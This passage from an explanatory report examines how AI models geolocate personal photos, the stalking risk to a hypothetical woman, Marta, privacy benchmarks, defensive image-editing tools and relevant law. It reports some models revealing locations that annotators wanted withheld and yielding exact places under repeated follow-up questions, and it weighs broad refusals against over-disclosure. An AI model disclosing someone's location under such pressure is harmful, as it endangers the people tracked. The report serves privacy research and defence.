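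They also set the limit at the country and gave a map service the clues left in the replies that got through. Even with the best moderator, the service placed 3% of the photos within 20 km of where they were taken. At that rate, it would place 30,000 out of a million photos, which the researchers think may be too many for a platform trying to prevent large-scale automated phishing.

This design works best when the photo's owner can set the limit. Marta might choose "country only" on a social network, but her former partner could save the picture and upload it to a chatbot that has no record of her choice. A fixed city-level limit wouldn't protect her from him either, because he may have already narrowed her whereabouts to five towns and want to know which one.

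### Judging by context

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. If Marta gives her doctor her address, the doctor can pass it to an ambulance crew but not to Marta's former partner. By the same reasoning, showing friends a photo of her new balcony doesn't give strangers permission to work out which building it's in.

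Yang, Mendes and colleagues turned this idea into a test called VLM-GeoPrivacy in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (2026). They started with more than 100,000 photos from public collections and selected 1,200 with something sensitive in them, such as a person, a protest or a number plate. Annotators answered seven questions about each photo, including whether the photographer seemed to want to show the place and whether anyone's face was visible. The last question was how much a model should reveal: the exact place, the country or city, or nothing more specific than a continent.

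The annotators agreed well on this last question, with a score of 0.83 on 200 photos, but they were following detailed guidelines and had practised on earlier examples. Under those guidelines, the default was to withhold the location for homes, children, religious gatherings, politically sensitive events and illegal acts. Trained people can therefore apply these rules consistently, but the public might not choose the same rules.

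Chen and colleagues counted the labels on the 1,198 photos still available. The annotators wanted the location withheld for 485, limited to the country or city for 240, and given exactly for 473. The last two rows of the table show how two very crude rules would score, based on these counts.

| Model or rule | Matched the annotators | Revealed too much | Revealed too little | Gave a location that they wanted withheld |
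|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% | 86.0% |
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 20.4% |
| Always withhold | 40.5% | 0% | 59.5% | 0% |
| Always give the exact place | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages in the last column cover only the photos whose location the annotators wanted withheld. The best of the 14 models, o3, agreed with the annotators only nine percentage points more often than a rule that refuses everything. Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well but made the opposite mistakes. The difference matters a lot to Marta, because an answer that is too vague only inconveniences the user, while one that is too exact may reveal where she lives.

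The OpenAI and Google models did better when given a list of levels to choose from, with guidelines, and GPT-5 then matched the annotators on 64.7% of the photos. Claude Sonnet 4 and all six open models did worse with the list. Showing GPT-5 three similar photos with the annotators' decisions cut its rate of revealing too much by 24.9%. GPT-4.1-mini was less likely than the larger GPT-4.1 to reveal too much, and Yang and colleagues think that smaller models hold back because they are less sure of the location. If so, models will lose some of this caution as they get better at geolocation.

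Follow-up questions made the models more likely to give a photo's exact location when the photographer didn't seem to want to share it. The rate for o3 rose from 34.7% after one question to 97.2% after several, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose only from 5.4% to 6.8%.

The test leaves out the part of Nissenbaum's theory that considers who receives the information. The model is given the photo but isn't told who is asking, so Yang and colleagues judge whether an answer would be appropriate no matter who asks. It may be safe to tell almost anyone where a photo of Marta in front of a well-known church was taken, but dangerous to tell one particular man.

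### Steering a model towards the right level

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that models can contain a signal about how much to reveal even when their answers don't reflect it. They examined four small open models, which turn the photo and the question into a long list of internal numbers before writing an answer. A simple formula applied to those numbers predicted the annotators' choice for 54% to 59% of the photos, while the models' own answers matched it for only 28% to 47%.

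Their system has two steps. A router uses the internal numbers to place each photo on a scale from "give the exact place" to "withhold", and two cut-off points divide the scale into the three levels. The system then shifts the numbers as the model writes:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h stands for the model's internal numbers at one stage of processing, h′ for the adjusted version, and α for the strength of the adjustment. The direction v comes from comparing the internal numbers during vague or exact answers with those during answers that name only a country or city. The system pushes towards less detail if the router selects "withhold", pushes towards more if it selects "exact place", and makes no adjustment at the middle level.

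With steering, the four models matched the annotators on 54% to 59% of the test photos, up from 33% to 47%. Their scores on general image questions fell by less than three percentage points in 11 of 12 comparisons. But they still gave a location for 33% to 54% of the photos where the annotators wanted it withheld. Conventional training on example answers worked better for two of the models. Even when the researchers gave the system the right level for every photo, the answers matched it only 65% to 74% of the time, so choosing the level is only part of the difficulty.

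Chen and colleagues also tried steering on DoxBench, after rebuilding the router and the directions from some of its photos. Steering improved the models, raising the best one's accuracy from 21% to 44%. The researchers had decided that a model should withhold the location of any home, a rule that applied to 65 of the 101 test photos. Refusing every request would therefore have scored 64%, 20 points higher than the best steered model.

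### When each request looks harmless

Suppose Marta's former partner asks about a photo of a canal on Monday, a swimming pool on Thursday and a café terrace on Saturday. None of the photos shows a home or anything else on the guidelines' list, so a model that evaluates each one separately may name all three places. From those places, he could work out her town and part of her weekly routine. DoxBench and VLM-GeoPrivacy evaluate photos one at a time, and each conversation in GPTGeoChat concerns a single photo, so none of them tests whether a model would detect the series.

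If the former partner uploads all three photos in one conversation, the model has some clues to his purpose. The same woman may appear in several of them, and he may ask which place she visits most often or when she is usually there. But someone sorting a late mother's photo albums would also upload many pictures of one woman and ask about places and dates. A model could respond by naming only countries or cities once the questions turn from the places to the person. This would be a minor nuisance for the person sorting albums, but the former partner could get around it by starting a new conversation for each photo.

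Memory could link those conversations, as it let o3 draw on earlier chats in Willison's test. But to detect that Marta's former partner is tracking her, the system would have to keep a record of which woman he keeps asking about and where she has been, and it might also have to compare faces. The company would then hold a location trail for a person who may never have used its product. He could also avoid the check by switching memory off or opening another account.

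A recurring task is easier to judge because the user has to describe what the model should keep doing. If a user asks a model to check Marta's account every day and report where she took each new photo, the purpose is clear before she posts the first one, and the model can refuse without examining anyone's past conversations. The user might claim the account is his own, but the company could ask him to prove it by logging in. Refusal is probably most justified here, since few people need a daily report on where someone else has been.

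Otherwise, the company has to look for patterns across its users, and false alarms become a problem. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot to locate photos, and 100 of them are tracking someone. A detector that catches 90% of the trackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 trackers and 9,999 other people. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. If employees reviewed every case, they would see the conversations and photos of about 10,000 innocent people.

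The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. A vaguer answer does the user little harm, and an automatic system can give one without a person reading anything. Closing the account or calling the police should require much stronger evidence, such as the explicit threats in the Florida case, in which OpenAI reported a user to the FBI.

### Does refusing achieve anything?

Even a perfect rule would apply only to the companies that adopt it. Someone who runs a free model at home, such as either of the two McAfee tested, can leave out steering and other protections.

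The open alternatives are quite good. In Anthropic's September 2026 test, the open-weight Kimi K3 placed about 70% as many photos within 1 km as the best model did. Marta's former partner could also use a commercial geolocation service or, in some countries, buy her address from a people-search website.

The argument for refusing anyway is that extra effort stops some people. A jealous man can ask a chatbot about a photo within seconds. Finding suitable hardware and setting up a model takes longer, and some people will lose interest or think better of it. This seems plausible, but no study cited here measures how many give up. After GeoSpy closed to the public, nobody reported whether the users who had asked for help finding women went elsewhere. Hibiki Sato was willing to study the reflections in a singer's eyes, so a refusal probably would not have stopped him.

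Broad refusals would also hinder people with good reasons to ask. Journalists already have little control over which models they can use. GIJN reported in 2025 that the OpenAI models that did best in Bellingcat's tests were still unavailable in ChatGPT after the company restored GPT-4o for paying users. If chatbots refused every location question, many journalists would have to locate more photos by hand or run a model themselves.

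Because the benefit of refusing is uncertain, narrow refusals are easier to justify than broad ones. A model could decline to locate homes or follow other people's accounts, and it could name only the country or city when someone appears in a photo that wasn't meant to show the place. The tourist would still get the name of the square, and the journalist could still check most street scenes. Marta's former partner could still learn her town from a photo of a landmark, but he would have to find her street some other way.

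## What can people do to protect the photos they post?

Marta can't control which model her former partner uses, but she decides what she posts, when she posts it and who can see it. To find her through her photos, he has to see them, work out where she took them and recognise which of those places she goes back to. To catch her somewhere, he also has to get there before she leaves. Each ordinary precaution makes one of these steps harder. The ranking below is a judgement for someone in Marta's position, and it favours measures that work even if she can't guess which details a model will use.

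| Rank | Measure | What it makes harder | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A smaller audience | Seeing the photos | Copies people already have, and friends' public posts |
| 2 | Keeping home, work and other regular places out of view | Finding a place she returns to | Her town, and whatever her captions mention |
| 3 | Posting later | Reaching her while she is there | Her home, and anywhere she goes every week |
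| 4 | Cropping or covering clues | Working out the place | Every clue she missed |
| 5 | Removing metadata | Reading coordinates from the file | Everything in the picture |

Sharing photos with fewer people hides all the clues in them from everyone else, but the audience has to be very small. *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs* (Ma, Sarsenbayeva and colleagues, 2025) notes that people tend to underestimate how many others see their posts. Suppose each follower has a 1% chance of showing Marta's photos to her former partner. The chance that at least one does is 95% with 300 followers and 18% with 20 close friends.

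To keep regular places out of their photos, people mainly need to leave out the view from their window, the front of their building and their street. Indoor photos carry some risk too, because a recognisable kitchen can link one post to another.

Posting a photo only after leaving works well for a restaurant someone visits once. It does little for a swimming pool they visit every Thursday, because a stalker can wait there the next week. Posting a month's photos in one evening helps a bit more, since it also hides the days and hours when they were taken.

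Cropping adds little protection because the remaining clues often reveal the same place. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which filters and cropping hid the location of at most 19% of photos that a computer could otherwise locate. Removing metadata adds the least because many platforms already strip coordinates, but it still matters when people send the original file.

None of these steps is enough by itself to protect photos that have already been posted. Making an account private hides old posts from strangers but not from existing followers, and deleting a photo doesn't delete other people's copies. If Marta has time to check only some of her old posts, she should probably start with those that show her current home.

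Friends' posts are harder to control. Marta can remove a tag from a birthday picture, but the picture stays up, and a former partner already knows whose accounts to check. Asking a few close friends to keep such photos private, or at least to wait before posting them, may protect her more than spending another hour editing her own.

### What people did when an app showed them their clues

Ma and colleagues tested whether seeing the location clues in their own photos would make people more careful. They recruited 19 iPhone users aged 19 to 37, 15 of them women, who posted photos at least once a week and had at least 100 followers. For two weeks, they ran photos through an app that highlighted any text it could read and used GPT-4 to estimate where each photo was taken. Participants could then blur parts of the photo, crop them out or cover them with a sticker, and check the photo again.

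The participants checked 682 photos, and the app flagged 54.7% of them. Nearly four-fifths of the flagged photos contained text, while about half contained a landmark or other recognisable place. The app seems to have counted all readable text, whether or not it revealed a location, so the share of risky photos was probably lower than 54.7%.

In interviews afterwards, 14 participants said they were surprised by what the app could detect. One had uploaded a picture of a lecture hall with a small university emblem in the corner, and the app named the university. Ten said they intended to change how they took or shared photos, for example by pointing the camera away from street names. Seven said they would think more carefully before posting.

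These are intentions, and the researchers didn't track what anyone posted. The study also had no comparison group, and people who volunteer for a privacy study may already care more about privacy than most. Three participants said the app made them more comfortable about sharing photos. That could backfire, because a clean result meant only that the app found no text and GPT-4 couldn't name the place, which a newer model might be able to do.

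### Why the simplest technical defences fall short

Luo and colleagues tried filtering requests, telling models to protect privacy, adding visual noise and covering clues, and found none of these defences reliable. Xu and colleagues later added random noise to the DoxBench photos and tested eight models on them. The noise made Claude Opus 4 less accurate but hardly affected some of the others. GPT-5 named the right street for 13.5% of the original photos and 16.8% of the noisy ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures were 12.1% and 17.4%. These increases may be due to chance, but the noise clearly didn't protect against either model.

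Two kinds of methods are more promising. One makes faint changes across the whole picture, designed to mislead a model without people noticing. The other visibly edits a few clues, such as the name on a shop.

### Faint changes across the picture

Small, coordinated changes to a photo's pixels can greatly alter how a model represents it internally, even if a person sees almost no difference. But Marta doesn't know which model her former partner will use, so she has to design the changes for a model she can examine and hope they mislead other models too.

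In September 2026, Wang and colleagues described a method that uses GeoCLIP, a model that matches photos to coordinates. GeoCLIP produces one list of numbers for a photo, v, and another for a place on the map, g, and then compares them:

similarity = (v · g) / (|v| × |g|)

The similarity score is higher when the photo fits the place better. The method picks a false place and uses an image generator to rebuild the photo in small steps, adjusting it at each step towards a higher score for that place. Other terms in the calculation keep surfaces smooth and edges where they were.

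The method is much better at hiding the street where a photo was taken than the town. On DoxBench photos of recognisable people at home, GPT-5 placed 19.1% of the originals within 1 km of their true location, but only 2.3% of the protected versions. The share it placed within 25 km fell from 59.3% to 33.2% with protection. Results for Claude Opus 4.5 were similar, and all five models tested placed fewer than 5% of the protected versions within 1 km. Protection was weaker for photos of homes with nobody recognisable in them. GPT-5 still placed 63.4% of those within 25 km, down from 78.2%.

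Three experts rated the protected photos above 4.85 out of 5 for both naturalness and similarity to the originals, although the method can spoil small text. Protecting one photo took about two minutes on a powerful graphics card.

### Visible edits that replace clues

Removing the most obvious clue often does little to hide a photo's location. In one example, Xu and colleagues removed the most distinctive shopfront from a photo of a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, and the model still identified the city from the rest of the scene. When they instead added a plaque with the name of José Martí, the Cuban writer, the model's answer changed to Coral Gables, Florida.

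*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared removing location clues from photos with replacing them with clues to another place, using 525 outdoor photos without famous landmarks. GPT-5-mini placed 48.4% of the original photos within 25 km of their true location. Removing clues lowered this only to 44.0%, while replacing them lowered it to 9.1%. The share placed within 1 km fell from 17.0% to 10.9% with removal and to 2.5% with replacement.

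The GeoShift system first notes what should stay the same, such as the climate, terrain and vegetation. It then chooses a false location with similar features and changes about three small clues to match it. In one photo from San Diego, it renamed a ship, replaced the word "Berkeley" with "Sydney" and turned a US flag into an Australian one. The picture still looks natural, but anyone who wanted to show friends that ship would have to post it under a false name. A false address could also lead an angry former partner to someone else's street.

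Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GeoEdit*, decide which clues to edit by estimating how much each one contributes:

importance of a clue = P(located | all clues) − P(located | all clues except this one)

This works less well when clues overlap. If both the church tower and the bins in Marta's photo identify her town, removing either one alone changes the probability very little, so both may look unimportant. GeoEdit partly makes up for this by testing each edited picture on a model and trying again if the protection is too weak.

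GPT-5.1 placed 29.6% of 1,553 everyday photos within 1 km of where they were taken, but 2.6% after GeoEdit altered them. Results were similar for five other models. One of two human judges liked the edited photos about as much as the originals, but the other preferred the originals about 60% of the time.

Two different systems are called GeoCloak. The one that Xu and colleagues published in November edits a single clue. It ranks the clues like this, where v is the share of the picture a clue fills and r is a model's estimate of how revealing it is, from 0 to 1:

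score = 0.8 × (1 − v) + 0.2 × r

The formula strongly favours small edits. A sticker that fills 1% of the picture and has a relevance of 0.3 scores 0.852, while a shopfront that fills 20% and has a relevance of 1 scores 0.84. The system then makes three versions of the photo: one with the clue removed, one with it replaced by a false clue, and one with a false clue added alongside it. It keeps the version that moves o3's answer furthest. On DoxBench, the share of photos that GPT-5 placed in the right city fell from 32.2% to 9.5%.

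The other *GeoCloak*, which Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) published in October, can edit several clues and also add faint changes. After each edit, it checks that the main objects are still there and tries to locate the picture again, stopping when it can no longer identify the right country. The benchmark contained 1,779 photos, but the main results exclude those dominated by world-famous landmarks. Across 11 combinations of models and methods, the average share of photos placed in the right city fell from 41.2% to 9.9%. Protecting a photo typically took 8.3 minutes and cost 32 cents.

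| System | Model in this comparison | Right city, before → after | Right street or within 1 km, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: faint changes | GPT-5 | 59.3% → 33.2% | 19.1% → 2.3% |
| Shi and colleagues: visible edits | GPT-5-mini | 48.4% → 9.1% | 17.0% → 2.5% |
| Yan and colleagues: visible edits | GPT-5.1 | 61.9% → 5.7% | 29.6% → 2.6% |
| Wu, Li and colleagues: both | Average of 11 set-ups | 41.2% → 9.9% | – |
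| Xu and colleagues: visible edits | GPT-5 | 32.2% → 9.5% | 13.5% → 3.1% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the photos differ and "right city" means within 25 km in the first three rows and the correct name in the last two. Wu, Li and colleagues made a better comparison of the two families by switching off parts of their own system. On one set of photos, the share placed in the right city fell from 24.1% to 15.4% with faint changes alone, 5.1% with visible edits alone and 4.0% with both. Their system kept the faint changes weak to preserve the picture, which limited their effect.

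Two people also rated the pictures without knowing which system had made them. They gave this GeoCloak 4.43 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 2.63 and 2.53 for two older systems that use faint changes. Several of the papers also compare pictures using an automatic score from a model called CLIP. That score is less fair to the older systems because they work by changing how CLIP models represent a picture, so a low score may partly show that they worked as intended.

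All this is still a lot to ask of Marta. Most of these systems need the location where she took the photo, and many of the versions tested send the photo to an AI company's servers. The test results may also go out of date. None of the five papers tested Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Fable models, which were among the best in Bellingcat's October 2026 test.

### When the observer expects changes

Wu, Li and colleagues told models that a photo might contain false clues and to ignore any that seemed suspicious. The models then named the right city for 15.9% of protected photos, up from 11.1%, but did slightly worse on unprotected ones. Training a small model on protected photos raised its accuracy on them from 6.4% to 11.3%, still less than half of the 24.5% it achieved on the originals.

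Shi and colleagues let an informed observer ask for three locations instead of one. GPT-5-mini then had at least one answer within 25 km of the true location for 27.1% of protected photos, up from 9.1% with a single answer. Some of that gain comes from having more guesses. Among the photos that a model could still locate precisely, Shi and colleagues found that it had detected the conflict between clues in 65% of cases.

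Later processing can weaken the protection that faint changes provide. When Wang and colleagues applied an existing clean-up method to their protected pictures, GPT-5's mean error fell from 194 km to 50 km. The share that Claude Opus 4.5 placed within 1 km rose from 0% to 13%, compared with 23% for unprotected photos. Ordinary resizing and compression also raised this share to 10%, even though the mean error increased. Marta could therefore lose some protection just by uploading the picture to a site that resizes or compresses it.

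Yan and colleagues found that GeoEdit held up well against compression, blurring and more careful reasoning, but they didn't test it against a model set up to look for edits. Xu and colleagues describe testing against adaptive observers as an open challenge. A former partner also has information that the models lacked. If he knows that Marta still works in northern England, an Australian flag won't convince him that she lives in Sydney.

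### Does the protection survive several posts?

Wang and colleagues tested two ways of combining evidence. In the first, five models each estimated where a single photo was taken, and a sixth combined their answers. Protection reduced the share of photos located to within 25 km from 70% to 33%, and to within 1 km from 17% to 10%. The paper reports a sample of 150 photos, but the percentages fit a sample of 30. If it was 30, the 1 km result is a drop from five photos to three, which could easily be chance.

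The second test is closer to Marta's situation because it combined three photos from one post.

| Model | Within 25 km, unprotected → protected | Within 1 km, unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% → 25% | 33% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% → 44% | 25% → 11% |

As noted earlier, the reported sample of 50 sets is doubtful, and these percentages would fit a sample of eight or nine. If so, Claude Opus 4.5 went from locating two of eight sets within 1 km to locating one of nine.

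They also report that protection multiplied the mean error by up to 23 for sets of three photos, more than for single photos, but this is mainly because the error for unprotected sets was so small. With protected photos, Claude Opus 4.5's mean error was 117 km for sets of three and 135 km for single photos, and GPT-5's was also lower for sets. Combining protected photos therefore seems to have helped the observer, as one would expect, although the samples are too small to show by how much.

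A year of posts is harder to protect than a single photo. If Marta protected 240 photos with GeoShift and GPT-5-mini performed as it did in the test by Shi and colleagues, the model would place about six within 1 km of the right spot, down from 41 without GeoShift, and about 22 within 25 km. If GeoShift chose a different false location for each photo, the wrong answers would scatter, but many of those 22 would cluster around her town. Someone who mapped all the answers might notice the cluster.

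Shi and colleagues suggest sending all the photos from one place to the same false location, with matching edits, but they haven't tested this. It would remove the scatter, but Marta would have to keep the false location consistent in every photo, caption and reply. One unedited photo could still reveal the real location. Suppose she changes the street sign in ten pictures from her balcony, and a friend posts an eleventh with the real sign. The railing and plants show that all eleven were taken from the same balcony, so the friend's photo gives the location of the other ten.

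If Marta replaces a photo with an edited version, an old copy can reveal even more, because anyone who saved the original can compare the two and see which clues she chose to hide. No published test seems to cover an account that mixes protected and unprotected photos, although almost every real account would.

### What platforms could do

A platform could check a photo before it is posted and warn the user. Some participants in the study by Ma and colleagues wanted this inside the apps they already use, and a few preferred a warning while taking the picture. Shi and colleagues also suggest a simple version that flags risky photos without editing them.

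Too many warnings would soon lose their effect. At the rate Ma and colleagues' app flagged photos, Marta would get about 11 warnings a month for 20 photos, and one participant said that seeing them too often could be numbing. Warnings would probably work better if they were saved for photos that seem to show a home, or that someone is about to post from the place where they were taken. The second kind of warning could include a button that delays the post until the user has left.

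Checking photos one at a time would still miss much of the danger, because many attributes show up only when posts are viewed together, as Peng and colleagues found with their fictional accounts. A platform could instead audit the whole account, as LPAuditor did with geotagged tweets. It might tell Marta that 14 photos show the same window and that one includes a readable street sign, then offer to hide all 14. This would help most with old posts, which few people will check by hand.

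But to run such an audit, the platform has to assemble the trail that Marta wants to avoid creating. It would be safer to do the analysis on her phone, show the results only to her and delete them afterwards. The tool should also work only on the user's own account. If it worked on any public profile, her former partner could use it to track her.

Wang and colleagues suggest that platforms could also alter photos at upload, with the user's consent. At two minutes per photo, a platform that receives 100 million photos a day would need about 141,000 graphics cards running constantly. It would need far fewer if it offered the service only to people who ask for it, such as those who have left a violent partner. Even then, the platform couldn't protect photos that these users' friends post elsewhere.

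## What does the law say about locating a person from their posts?

Suppose Marta's former partner finds her public account. Every evening for four months, he uploads her new photos to a chatbot, asks where she took them and marks the answers on a map. By the end he has tried to locate 80 photos. He never writes to her, and she doesn't know he is doing it.

None of the laws discussed here mentions photo geolocation, so the answers depend on how their general wording applies to this new method. They also depend on who is locating the person, because different rules apply to a former partner, an AI company and the police.

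### When does it become stalking?

The US federal stalking statute, section 2261A in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers anyone who uses the mail, an "interactive computer service" or a similar facility to engage in a harmful course of conduct. A social network or a chatbot would almost certainly count. FindLaw (2024) defines a course of conduct as a pattern of two or more acts that shows a continuity of purpose. Uploading eighty of one woman's photos is a pattern, unlike a single search for one photo, and the map would help to prove the purpose.

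Prosecutors must also prove intent, because the statute covers surveillance only if he meant to kill, injure, harass or intimidate her. If he watches her because he misses her and doesn't intend to ever act on what he learns, he probably hasn't committed this crime, however disturbing she would find it.

His conduct must also either put Marta in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or cause, attempt to cause, or "be reasonably expected to cause" substantial emotional distress. The last option matters for silent watching because it doesn't require Marta to have suffered any distress yet. A defence lawyer could argue that nobody expects distress from something the victim was never meant to discover, and the wording doesn't settle that argument.

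A separate part of the statute covers travel across a state line and doesn't require a course of conduct. If he locates one photo and drives to another state intending to harass her, what he does on that trip may be enough to violate it.

In England and Wales, the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* also requires a course of conduct, which for a single victim means conduct on at least two occasions. Parliament added a stalking offence in 2012. Section 2A of the Act lists acts associated with stalking, including monitoring someone's use of the internet and "watching or spying on a person". *Get Informed*, by the stalking charity Paladin, includes tagged images among the ways stalkers monitor where someone is. Marta doesn't tag her photos, but working out where they were taken can serve the same purpose.

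English prosecutors have to prove that he knew, or ought to have known, that his conduct amounted to harassment, but not that he meant to harm her. Wanting only to check she was safe would be no defence if a reasonable person with the same information would have seen his conduct as harassment.

Silence is a bigger obstacle in England, because the conduct must amount to harassment, which the Act links to alarm and distress. In *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013), the UK Supreme Court described harassment as conduct that is calculated to cause alarm, fear or distress and does cause it. That is hard to show while Marta doesn't know about the monitoring. If she later finds the map, prosecutors could argue that the four months of monitoring have distressed her. A more serious offence applies if stalking makes her fear violence on at least two occasions, or causes serious alarm or distress that substantially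 disrupts her daily life.

| What he does | US federal law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Locates one photo and stops | No course of conduct | No course of conduct |
| Locates every new post in secret | A course of conduct, but a crime only with intent to harass, intimidate or hurt her | A course of conduct, but probably not harassment until she finds out |
| Sends her a list of the places she has been | Much stronger evidence of intent and distress | Probably stalking if he does it more than once, or after months of watching |
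| Locates one photo and goes to find her | Possibly a crime if he crosses a state line to harass her | One occasion, unless other conduct forms a pattern with it |

A recurring AI task makes the acts harder to count. He might give one instruction, and the software then checks her account every day. Opening each alert would probably count as a further act, but neither law mentions automation.

The police in England and Wales may be able to act before they can prove an offence. Under the Stalking Protection Act 2019, they can ask a court for an order against someone who has carried out acts associated with stalking and poses a risk to another person. The order could forbid him to look at Marta's accounts. An order that only barred him from approaching or contacting her would still let him read her public posts.

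### Is a guessed location personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law, and the UK has kept a version with much the same wording. Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it specifically mentions location data. The name of a canal becomes personal data only when it is linked to such a person, as in "Marta was on this towpath on Tuesday", whether her phone recorded the location or a model inferred it from a photo.

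An inference about where someone lives can be personal data even if it is wrong. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would make little sense if the law didn't cover wrong information. If the chatbot places Marta at an address where she has never lived, the address is still personal data about her.

Luo and colleagues link their three levels of privacy risk to legal provisions. They cite Article 4(1) for photos of a recognisable person, but only California's rule on postal addresses for photos of a home with nobody recognisable in them. This seems too narrow, because if the photo is on Marta's account, the account connects the home to her even when she isn't in the picture.

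The GDPR has no general exception for information that someone has made public. It does let others use sensitive data, such as health data, if the person has "manifestly" made it public, but Marta may have published a picture of a waiting room without publishing the name of the clinic. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the stricter rules for sensitive data also cover information that reveals something sensitive indirectly, so they could cover a location that points to a fertility clinic.

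### Where the household exemption ends

The former partner's best defence under the GDPR is Article 2(2)(c), which exempts individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". Under this exemption, people can write down a friend's birthday without needing a legal basis. The regulation's introductory text also gives keeping an address book and using social networks as examples.

He clearly loses the exemption if he puts the map on a public website. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice refused to apply it to a woman who had published details about her fellow church volunteers online, where anyone could read them. He would also lose it if he were a private detective working for a client.

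A map that he keeps to himself is a harder case. In *Ryneš* (2014), the court held that the exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street, because it was directed outwards from the owner's private setting. Following another adult's movements around a town seems at least as outwardly directed. But he is only reading a social network, which the regulation gives as an example of personal activity. No court seems to have decided whether the exemption covers locating someone's photos in private. Even if Marta won that argument, a complaint to a data protection authority would be a slow way to stop a man who may be dangerous, so stalking law is probably more useful to her.

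### What the AI company has to do

The exemption doesn't cover the company that runs the chatbot. According to the same introductory text, the GDPR applies to those who provide the means for personal or household activities.

The company's duties depend largely on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, or a processor, which acts on someone else's instructions. A company that stores users' photos or trains models on them is probably a controller for those purposes. It is less clear whether the company is also a controller when its model answers an individual user's question.

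As a controller, the company needs a legal basis for using Marta's data, most likely "legitimate interests", which requires it to weigh its own and its users' interests against hers. Her interests could weigh heavily, because she never agreed to anything and the photos may show her home. The company must also build data protection into the design of its product, and assess the risks beforehand if they are likely to be high. Limiting the naming of private homes would be one way to meet the design duty, though the GDPR doesn't prescribe it.

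Marta also has the right to ask the company what data it holds about her, to object to its use and, in some cases, to have it deleted. But she doesn't know that her former partner has uploaded anything, and the company may not know that the woman in the photos is Marta. Under Article 11, a controller doesn't have to collect extra information to identify someone if the only purpose is to comply with the regulation.

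The GDPR can apply to a company outside Europe. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* describes a UK judgment against Clearview, an American firm that copied photos from the web to build a face-search database for police forces. Clearview had appealed against a fine, arguing that the GDPR didn't cover its business, and lost on that point. A foreign service that collects photos to locate people in Britain would face a similar argument that the GDPR covers it. The comparison is weaker for a chatbot that only receives the pictures its users upload, and weaker still for a developer whose model runs on the former partner's own computer, since the developer never receives Marta's photos.

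### Is a guess "precise geolocation" in California?

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), gives extra protection to "precise geolocation". The California Legislature's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2025), a bill to amend the law, reprints the definition, which covers data that is "derived from a device" and that someone uses, or intends to use, to locate a person within a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres).

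Luo and colleagues quote the requirement that the data come from a device, but then count every model guess within 1,850 feet as precise geolocation. The law's wording partly supports them. It defines a device as any physical object that can connect to the internet, which includes a phone. Marta's photo came from her phone, and her former partner is using the photo to locate her.

The narrower reading, under which a location guessed from a photo is not precise geolocation, seems more natural. GPS coordinates are derived from a device in a way that a guess based on a church tower is not. If passing through a phone were enough, a typed message saying "I'm at the pool" would also be precise geolocation. Another section of California's code, on reproductive health clinics, makes the broad reading even harder to defend. Its definition, as quoted in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.99.90*,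 applies to a geographic area "as derived from a device", so there the location itself has to come from the device. A court could still read the two definitions differently, and none seems to have ruled on a guess from a photo.

Even on the broad reading, the benchmark measures something slightly different from the legal test. The legal test depends on what someone uses the data for, or intends to use it for, and the CCPA doesn't mention accuracy. A wrong address might qualify if a business produced it to locate Marta, but the benchmark counts only answers close enough to the true location.

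The reasoning models in the test gave precise answers 11.6% of the time on average, and the researchers conclude that such models have a "non-trivial capacity to enable CCPA violations". That conclusion goes too far. The law applies to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than $25 million (adjusted over time) or dealing in the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households, so it doesn't cover a private individual such as a former partner. Classifying information as sensitive also doesn't make it illegal to produce. It mainly gives Californians a right to limit what a business does with it.

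A guess that isn't precise geolocation may still be ordinary personal information. That category includes postal addresses, geolocation data and inferences a business draws to profile someone. The law also lists AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" among the formats it can take.

The exception for publicly available information removes much of this protection. It covers information that a business reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the general public, such as Marta's public photos. It also covers information that Marta tells someone without restricting the audience and that they then reveal, which could include a friend's post about her birthday.

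In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose its inferences about a consumer on request, even if it drew them from public information that it needn't disclose. By that reasoning, the exception could cover Marta's photo but not a business's conclusion about where she lives. The opinion isn't binding on courts, and it wasn't about photos.

### Can the police map public posts without a warrant?

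The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and police usually need a warrant to conduct one. An officer who looks at one of Marta's public posts isn't conducting a search in this sense, because anyone can see it. Under the mosaic theory, many observations that are lawful individually can together amount to a search, because they reveal far more together than any one of them does.

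In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a man's car and tracked it for 28 days. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they had physically interfered with the car, but five justices agreed, in separate opinions, that tracking someone for that long invades privacy even on public roads. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's phone location records from his phone carrier.

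The records in *Carpenter* were no more precise than a good guess from a photo. They placed the phone within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles (roughly 0.3 to 10 km²). A guess that counts as precise under California law covers 1 km². But the phone produced an average of 101 locations a day, while Marta's 240 posts gave an estimated 42 precise fixes in a year.

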